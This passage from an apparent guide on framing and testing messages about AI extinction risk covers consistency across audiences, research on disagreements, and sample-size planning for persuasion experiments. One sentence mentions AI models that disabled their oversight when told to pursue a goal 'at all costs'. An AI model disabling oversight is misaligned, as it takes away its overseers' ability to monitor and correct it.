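In *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a 2026 LessWrong post, a technology founder similarly argues that warning of extinction is a bad way to get the public to act. The founder doesn't deny the risk or want anyone to stop working on it, and thinks it can persuade legislators. The argument relies on a randomised trial by the Social Change Lab, which measured how willing 3,467 British adults were to act after reading about different AI harms. Environmental harms scored 100, job loss 58, harm to relationships 38 and extinction 14.

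Those scores seem to be relative to the top theme, so they don't show how many people would act on a warning about extinction. More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation, which is better evidence of action than a rating. The founder also contrasts the 300 people at an extinction-risk protest in London with the 1,800 who signed a petition against one data centre in a small Pennsylvania town. But marching takes much longer than signing a petition, so the comparison is unfair to the marchers.

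Soares mainly objects that people who talk about a harm they care less about will confuse their listeners and make them suspicious. They may also put off allies. An engineer who fears superintelligence but likes data centres has no reason to join a campaign about water use. Following the trial's ranking would make this problem worse, because a campaigner who did so would write about the environment, whatever she feared.

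The strategy is also public, so a lobbyist could read parts of *From Catastrophic to Concrete* aloud to a committee and ask whether the campaigner is really there about child safety. The question would do much less damage if she had already told the committee about her larger fear.

Leading with nearer harms may also produce the wrong laws. The founder's best counterexample is Britain's Online Safety Act. A campaign about the death of Molly Russell, a 14-year-old who had seen harmful content on Instagram, contributed to this broad law, which the government later extended to AI chatbots. The example shows that a law can expand, but the Act expanded to cover more kinds of harmful content, which doesn't help anyone check an AI system's goals. The founder admits that the overlap with rules for the most advanced AI is "the least proven claim here". The Seismic researchers also worry that campaigns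 about nearer harms could let opponents dismiss AI risk as a moral panic.

A campaigner can honestly mention the risk of extinction second if it appears in the same text and readers are likely to get that far. Many people read only the top of a leaflet, so a campaigner who starts with chatbots and children could add near the beginning, "I also have a bigger worry, which is that we could lose control of AI altogether."

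### Changing the words but not the claim

A third approach is to adapt the order, examples and vocabulary to each audience while keeping the claim the same. Barrett and colleagues recommend something like this for safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. They suggest technical reviewers, regulators and the public may each need a different version.

In practice ControlAI does this too. García Martínez chooses explanations and examples to suit the person in front of her, but she doesn't change what she says about the danger. She also recommends deciding in advance which parts of a policy proposal are essential and which are expendable. A writer can do the same with a text by treating the claim and its degree of confidence as essential and the analogies as expendable.

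Advocates can sometimes ask for less without changing what they say about the risk. A year after the veto of SB 1047, California passed SB 53, a milder law that requires leading developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Its supporters gave up much of what they had wanted but still named the danger. This partly supports both Soares's friend, who thought a milder bill could pass, and Soares, who wanted the danger stated.

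Sometimes the same text can be used for every audience. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders, who agree on very little, all endorsed a declaration of AI policy priorities. One of its headings was "Keeping Humans In Charge". A phrase that broad is easy to endorse because each signatory can interpret it differently.

Adapting a text to its audience can gradually lead a writer to say less than she believes. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites research suggesting that climate scientists may systematically understate risks to avoid seeming alarmist. A commenter on Soares's post described something similar among people worried about AI. According to the commenter, many would stop AI development if they could do so safely, but they see so many practical problems with a halt that they end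 up telling outsiders that stopping is naive.

A message can change between audiences without anyone lying. "AI could cause human extinction" becomes "AI could cause catastrophic harm" for a cautious official, then "AI poses severe risks" for a nervous co-signatory, then "AI raises important safety questions", which is mild enough for an AI company to use in an advertisement. Each change looks small compared with the previous draft. Leaflets tend to strengthen the claim instead, changing "could" to "will".

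### Choosing arguments for truth or for persuasion

A writer who says only true things still has to choose which ones to say. Readers debated this choice in the comments on Gates and Burns's post about the 28 machine-learning researchers, whose favourite reading barely mentioned existential risk. One commenter thought that starting with uncontroversial material might get researchers thinking about related problems, so that in a year they would be more ready for the larger argument or would work it out for themselves.

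Another reader was alarmed because the method would work just as well for a false conclusion. The reader wrote that people should "burn [it] with fire" if an argument can persuade whether or not it is true. The first commenter replied that nobody had suggested saying anything untrue, and that sceptics were welcome to use the same method. To the commenter, the method also seemed more honest than pushing people to accept existential risk all at once, because people who think a subject through may find a mistake in the argument.

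Being willing to have a method used on you is a good but incomplete test, because a selection of true facts can still mislead. For example, a writer might describe the AI models that disabled their oversight without mentioning the "at all costs" instruction. A stricter test is whether the writer could explain to readers how she chose the material. She would pass if she started with today's systems because readers know them best, but fail if she left out the instruction because it would have made them less worried.

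A commenter on the same survey raised a more basic objection in *Do you plan on doing any research into the cruxes of disagreement*, warning against assuming that the arguments are right and only the framing needs work. Many of the researchers seemed to know the basic arguments and didn't accept them. If a knowledgeable reader rejects an argument, the writer should find out why before rewriting it, since the reader may be right.

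### What people disagree about

Tailoring helps only if people reject a claim for a reason that wording can address. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the reasons people disagree in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, which often features AI researchers and executives. They used language models to split the guests' arguments into premises of five types. Then they paired optimistic arguments about existential risk with pessimistic ones and identified the premises that conflicted. Resolving some conflicts would also resolve others, so they counted the root disagreements separately.

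| Type of premise | Share of premises | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Present facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |
| Definitions | 5.5% | 4.1% |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements were over what will happen or what causes what. For example, the AI scientist Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy both consider human extinction unacceptable, but they disagree about whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up and whether people could recover from a failure. Using a softer word for extinction would not narrow either disagreement.

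Better definitions might resolve the 4% of disagreements that are about definitions, and appealing to an audience's values might help with some of the 11% that are about values. The rest need reasons and evidence. Good writing can still help, because speakers often leave out part of their reasoning. Across all the topics that Koçak and colleagues studied, 32% of the premises about cause and effect were unstated, and the models had to infer them. The most useful edit to many drafts may be to add the missing step in the reasoning.

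Disagreements about AI companions seemed to depend more on values and definitions, such as whether friendship with a machine counts as a real relationship, but the sample was too small to be sure. A writer who switches from extinction to chatbots and children may therefore be starting a different kind of argument, which evidence is less likely to settle.

These results come from guests on one podcast, who know far more about AI than most voters do. Two human reviewers checked 200 of the extracted arguments and had no reservations about 196, but judging which disagreement underlies another is harder. Finding the root disagreement also doesn't mean anyone will change their mind. Koçak and colleagues cite an earlier project in which experts on both sides spent months discussing AI risk. The project reached a similar diagnosis, but the two sides barely moved closer together.

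### Comparing the versions line by line

A writer can catch most inconsistencies by listing the claims, the confidence and the request in each version and putting the lists side by side. Suppose a campaigner thinks there is about a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI, and wants a ban on superintelligence. Her three texts might look like this:

| | Leaflet | Brief for a minister | Paper for researchers |
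|---|---|---|---|
| Can developers check a system's goals? | No | Not reliably | Not with high confidence |
| Worst outcome | Human extinction | Serious disruption | Permanent loss of control |
| Confidence | It will happen | Not given | About 10%, her own estimate |
| Request | Ban superintelligence | Testing before release | Better tests |

The first row needs only "yet" and "reliably" added to the leaflet. The second row is worse, because "serious disruption" could describe a rail strike. The other two outcomes in that row also differ from each other, since people could lose control of AI and survive. In the third row, the leaflet presents a 10% chance as a certainty.

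A campaigner can ask a minister and a researcher for different things, because a minister can require tests and a researcher can design them. But if she calls for a ban on superintelligence in her leaflet, she should also tell the minister directly. She could write, "I'd like a ban on superintelligence, but testing is worth having either way."

She could then put the same few sentences in all three texts and change only what surrounds them:

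> AI companies can't yet reliably check what goals their systems will pursue. I think there's about a 10% chance that people will permanently lose control of AI, and we might not survive that. I want a ban on building superintelligence until we know how to control it.

An empty box in the table can be a reasonable omission. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* hardly discusses superintelligence, but it explains why. An omission becomes a problem when someone who has read one version would feel misled on reading another.

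Whenever someone edits a text, the campaigner should check the new draft against her original list again, not against the previous draft. If she comes to think the chance is 5%, she should change the list first and then every text that uses the figure.

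## Testing a message before using it

If a campaigner has two drafts of a leaflet that make the same claims equally accurately, her own judgement is a poor guide to which will persuade more people. According to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024), people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups were no better than members of the public at predicting the effects of 172 political messages.

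General rules about persuasion don't help much either. *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters* (Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues, 2024) analysed 146 experiments in which American campaigns had tested 617 advertisements on more than 500,000 people. It included 39 checks on whether a feature, such as an angry tone or a cited fact, predicted an ad's effect. Only one link held in every set of elections with data on the feature: pushier ads improved opinions of the candidate, though they didn't consistently win votes. Yet ads were commonly 50% more or less effective than average, so testing them was worthwhile even though nobody could say in advance which would work best.

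### The steps in order

Suppose the campaigner wants to know whether to open her leaflet with the falconer story or with the plain version of the same claim.

1. Fix the outcome. If the leaflet is meant to convince people that developers can't yet reliably check an AI system's goals, she should measure agreement with that. If she measures ten unrelated outcomes and reports whichever one moved, she has about a 40% chance of a false alarm at the usual 5% threshold (1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).
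2. Write versions that differ in one respect. The claims, the confidence, the request and the length should match. Two or three literary openings by different writers are better than one, because a single story might fail only because readers dislike falcons.
3. Choose the comparison. Comparing the story with the plain version shows which is better. She also needs a group that reads something unrelated if she wants to know whether either version persuades anybody.
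4. Let chance decide who reads what, and keep everybody in the analysis. If half the story's readers give up and she drops them, she will be comparing people who like stories with people in general.
5. Ask the questions straight after the reading and again about ten days later.
6. Write down beforehand what result would change the text. She might decide to use the story only if it beats the plain version by at least 0.1 standard deviations after ten days, and only if the share who understand the claim falls by no more than five percentage points. Without such a rule, a writer who loves her falconer will find a reason to keep him.

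Questions for test readers should be about AI, not about the message. Across 151 pairs of messages, the one people rated as more persuasive was more effective only 58% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance.

### What the quicker methods miss

In a pre/post survey with no comparison group, respondents might rate their worry about AI, read a warning and then rate their worry again. They can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see, and may adjust their answers to match.

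The effect of participants' wish to please researchers is easy to overstate. Mummolo and Peterson (2018), in *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, ran online experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This didn't change the results, and even paying people to confirm the hypothesis had no consistent effect. De Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026) review the evidence in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* and conclude that good design normally deals with the problem. But Mummolo and Peterson compared randomly assigned groups, where a wish to please that is equally strong in both groups cancels out. This doesn't happen in a pre/post survey with only one group, so the campaigner can keep both rounds of questions and add a second, randomly assigned group.

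MaxDiff is a cheap way to narrow eighteen drafts to three, but it measures only their relative appeal. The remaining three then need a randomised test of whether they persuade people.

Dial tests help with editing because they show which sentence in a script loses the audience. But they record momentary reactions, and a listener can like a sentence without changing her mind. The script can also influence what participants say afterwards. After the August round of dial tests on AI risk, participants brought up *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and several other films. Engagious suggests that the new script may have prompted this by mentioning science fiction and Hollywood. The firm also played participants an optimistic script from the other side, and they didn't believe many of its claims about health, food and the economy. More campaigners should test the other side's message, since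 voters will hear both.

Sign-up rates measure a real action, but they depend on who agreed to meet. Suppose a campaign invites 1,000 legislators, 100 accept and 50 of those sign. The rate is 50% of the legislators it met and 5% of those it invited. If 40 of the 50 would have signed after a short email, the meetings added only ten signatures.

### How many readers a test needs

The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If it is 1.2 points on a five-point scale, a difference of 0.2 standard deviations is about a quarter of a point.

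Statistical power is the chance that an experiment will detect a difference that really exists. Researchers usually aim for 80%, which means accepting that they will miss a real difference one time in five. They also usually test at the 5% level, so that if the versions were equally good, chance alone would produce a "significant" difference in one experiment out of twenty. With two versions and equal groups, the number of readers needed for each version is:

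n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

Here d is the true difference, measured in standard deviations. The 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Because d is squared, halving the difference quadruples the number of readers needed.

Versions of a message tend to differ only slightly in persuasiveness. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face. The typical choice made a difference of about 0.2 standard deviations. Choices more closely related to register made a smaller difference, about 0.14 for using a metaphor and 0.04 for using intense language.

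| True difference, in standard deviations | Readers needed per version |
|---|---|
| 0.85 | 22 |
| 0.2 | about 390 |
| 0.14 | about 800 |
| 0.1 | about 1,570 |
| 0.04 | about 9,800 |

Results also vary a lot around these averages. For 28 of the 30 choices, O'Keefe and Hoeken couldn't rule out that the usually better option would do worse in the next study. For metaphor, the next result could plausibly range from 0.24 standard deviations worse than literal language to 0.53 better. A small difference between two messages doesn't mean that they failed, since both may be very persuasive.

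The first row of the table describes Field's experiment on AI experts, which had about 22 readers per text. A study that small can also exaggerate the differences it detects. An observed difference must be at least 0.59 standard deviations to count as significant, so a true difference of 0.2 that reached significance would look about three times its real size.

Testing whether a message changes what people do requires even larger samples, because few people act. If 10% of readers sign a petition after reading one version and 12% after reading another, an experiment needs about 3,800 readers per version to detect the difference reliably.

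A randomised test needs fewer readers if it asks the main question before the reading as well as after it. If people's two answers have a correlation of 0.7, the required number falls by 0.7², or about half, from 390 readers per version to roughly 200. *Increasing Precision in Survey Experiments Without Introducing Bias* reports large gains in precision from this approach, with little or no bias. A later check with 13,163 Americans, *New Evidence and Design Considerations for Repeated Measure Experiments in Survey Research*, found that asking beforehand consistently made effects look a little smaller. The gain in precision usually outweighs this drawback.

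Hewitt and colleagues estimate that testing an ad costs about $2.50 per participant. At that price, detecting a difference of 0.2 between two versions costs about $2,000, and detecting 0.1 costs about $7,900. Longer texts cost more to test. Hou and colleagues paid each participant $16.50 for a session that averaged 38 minutes.

### What is left after ten days

Most experiments on AI messages measure effects only minutes after participants read the message, so they don't show whether those effects last. *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects* (Coppock, 2017) reports 18 experiments on political subjects, with follow-up questions about ten days later. On average, 44% of the original effect remained. Large effects did not last better than small ones.

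Coppock expected the type of message to matter. In a simple model, a person's opinion is a weighted sum of the considerations she has in mind:

opinion = w₁c₁ + w₂c₂

A frame temporarily raises one of the weights, so she thinks more about safety, for example, and less about cost. New information adds a consideration, c₃, which she can keep after the weights return to their earlier values. As this model predicts, messages that Coppock had classed as mainly informative kept 58% of their effect, while those he expected to fade kept 18%.

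The 18% figure is less reliable than it looks because the average gives more weight to precise estimates, and about 85% of the weight belongs to a single experiment. In that experiment, people learned what economists thought of five policies, and 15% of the effect lasted. One could reasonably classify an expert consensus as information, and Coppock acknowledges that other classifications are possible. For AI risk, this experiment may be more useful than the average, because campaigners often begin with the list of famous scientists who signed the extinction statement. If that list affects people the way the economists' views did, much of the effect could be gone in ten days unless an argument follows.

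Full articles did better. *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion* (Coppock, Ekins and Kirby, 2018) describes one of the 18 experiments in detail. People read one of five real opinion pieces, on subjects such as climate and a flat tax, or read nothing. With the corrections in *Errata On Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018)*, the average immediate effect was 0.52 standard deviations, of which about 52% remained after ten days and 50% after thirty. If other texts follow the same pattern, a campaigner who can run only one follow-up loses little by doing it at ten days rather than thirty.

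A change of register adds no new claims, so by Coppock's reasoning its effect might fade as a framing effect does. But the effect of a story might last longer because people remember the story. Finding out requires a large follow-up survey. If one version leads by 0.2 standard deviations at first and half of that lead remains, the follow-up must detect a difference of 0.1, which takes 1,570 people per version. Coppock and colleagues got 84% of their participants back after ten days. At that rate, the campaigner would have to start with about 1,870 people per version.

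A survey can probably show which version of a message will lead more people to act, but not how many will. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* (O'Keefe, 2021) compared results from 317 studies and found that one message's advantage over another was very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. Intentions were the best guide to behaviour. Hewitt and colleagues expect real campaigns to have smaller effects than their surveys did, because people outside a survey may skip the message or see it in a worse format, and its effect has time to fade. When they simulated the benefits of testing, they assumed that the gaps between ads would shrink in the same proportion as the average effect, which is plausible but can't be confirmed with their survey data.

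### An experiment on register

The missing experiment on literary and plain prose could also cover policy and technical prose. All four versions would make the same argument, that developers can't yet reliably check what goals an AI system will pursue. Half the readers of each version would see a well-known AI scientist's name and position at the top, and the other half would see only "by an AI researcher", making eight groups. The experimenters would run the test separately with general readers, legislative staff and machine-learning researchers.

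The four short examples near the start of this reference wouldn't be suitable as written, because the technical one makes an extra point about systems detecting tests. Each register should have three texts of about 400 words, each by a different writer. Several machine-learning researchers who don't know the purpose should list the claims in every text, and the writers should revise until the lists match. The named scientist must have approved all twelve texts, or the experiment would deceive its readers.

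The main outcome for all three audiences would be agreement with the claim after ten days. As in the two-register design, participants could stop reading at any point and would take a quiz on the claim. Other outcomes should differ by audience. General readers would rank AI among other national problems and could sign a real petition. Legislative staff would say whether they would pass the text to their legislator and could ask for a one-page summary of a bill. Researchers would write down their strongest objection and could open a longer technical paper.

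The plain version is a sensible baseline, so literary, policy and technical prose are each compared with it. A strict correction for three comparisons raises the number of readers needed by about a third. The table uses that correction, combines the named and unnamed groups, and shows how many people need to complete the follow-up.

| Audience | Realistic total | Readers per register | Smallest difference it could reliably detect |
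|---|---|---|---|
| General readers | 8,400 | 2,100 | 0.10 |
| Machine-learning researchers | 1,580 | 395 | 0.23 |
| Legislative staff | 300 | 75 | 0.53 |

The sample size in the first row depends on the budget, while in the other two it depends on how many people are willing to take part. The figure for researchers is the size of the latest AI Impacts survey, which had a response rate of 10%. At that rate, the experimenters would have to invite about 16,000 researchers and then persuade those who took part to come back. The figure for staff assumes that Britain's 650 MPs have about 3,000 staff and that one in ten takes part. In both groups, those who agree to take part may already be unusually interested in AI.

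A broader definition of the policy audience would make recruitment easier. Coppock and colleagues recruited 2,181 "elites" for a second op-ed experiment by including journalists, economists and lawyers as well as lawmakers and congressional staff. The op-eds moved this group by 0.28 standard deviations, about half as much as they moved the public. But only 62% answered again after ten days. A result for lawyers and journalists also might not hold for a legislator's aide.

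It would also be hard to learn whether a famous name helps literary prose more than plain prose. Answering that means comparing two differences, which takes twice as many readers in each group as a simple comparison. Even with 1,050 general readers in each of the eight groups, the experiment could reliably detect an effect only if it were at least 0.17 standard deviations, and trying to detect one among staff would be pointless.

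With so few staff, the experimenters should drop two of the registers and compare only policy and literary prose. With 150 readers for each, they could detect a difference of about 0.32. Alternatively, each aide could read two texts about different claims, one in each register, with the pairing and order randomized. If an aide's two ratings correlate at 0.5, about 200 people would be enough to detect a difference of 0.2. This would work for ratings of how credible or useful a text is. It would work less well for beliefs, because the first text may affect how the aide thinks about the second, and seeing both styles could make the difference seem more important than it would in ordinary work.

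An email experiment like Schiff and Schiff's would not need volunteers. Their sample of about 7,300 state legislative offices would be nearly large enough to detect a rise from 10% to 12% in the share that open a briefing on AI risk if the experiment compared two versions, but far too small if it compared four.
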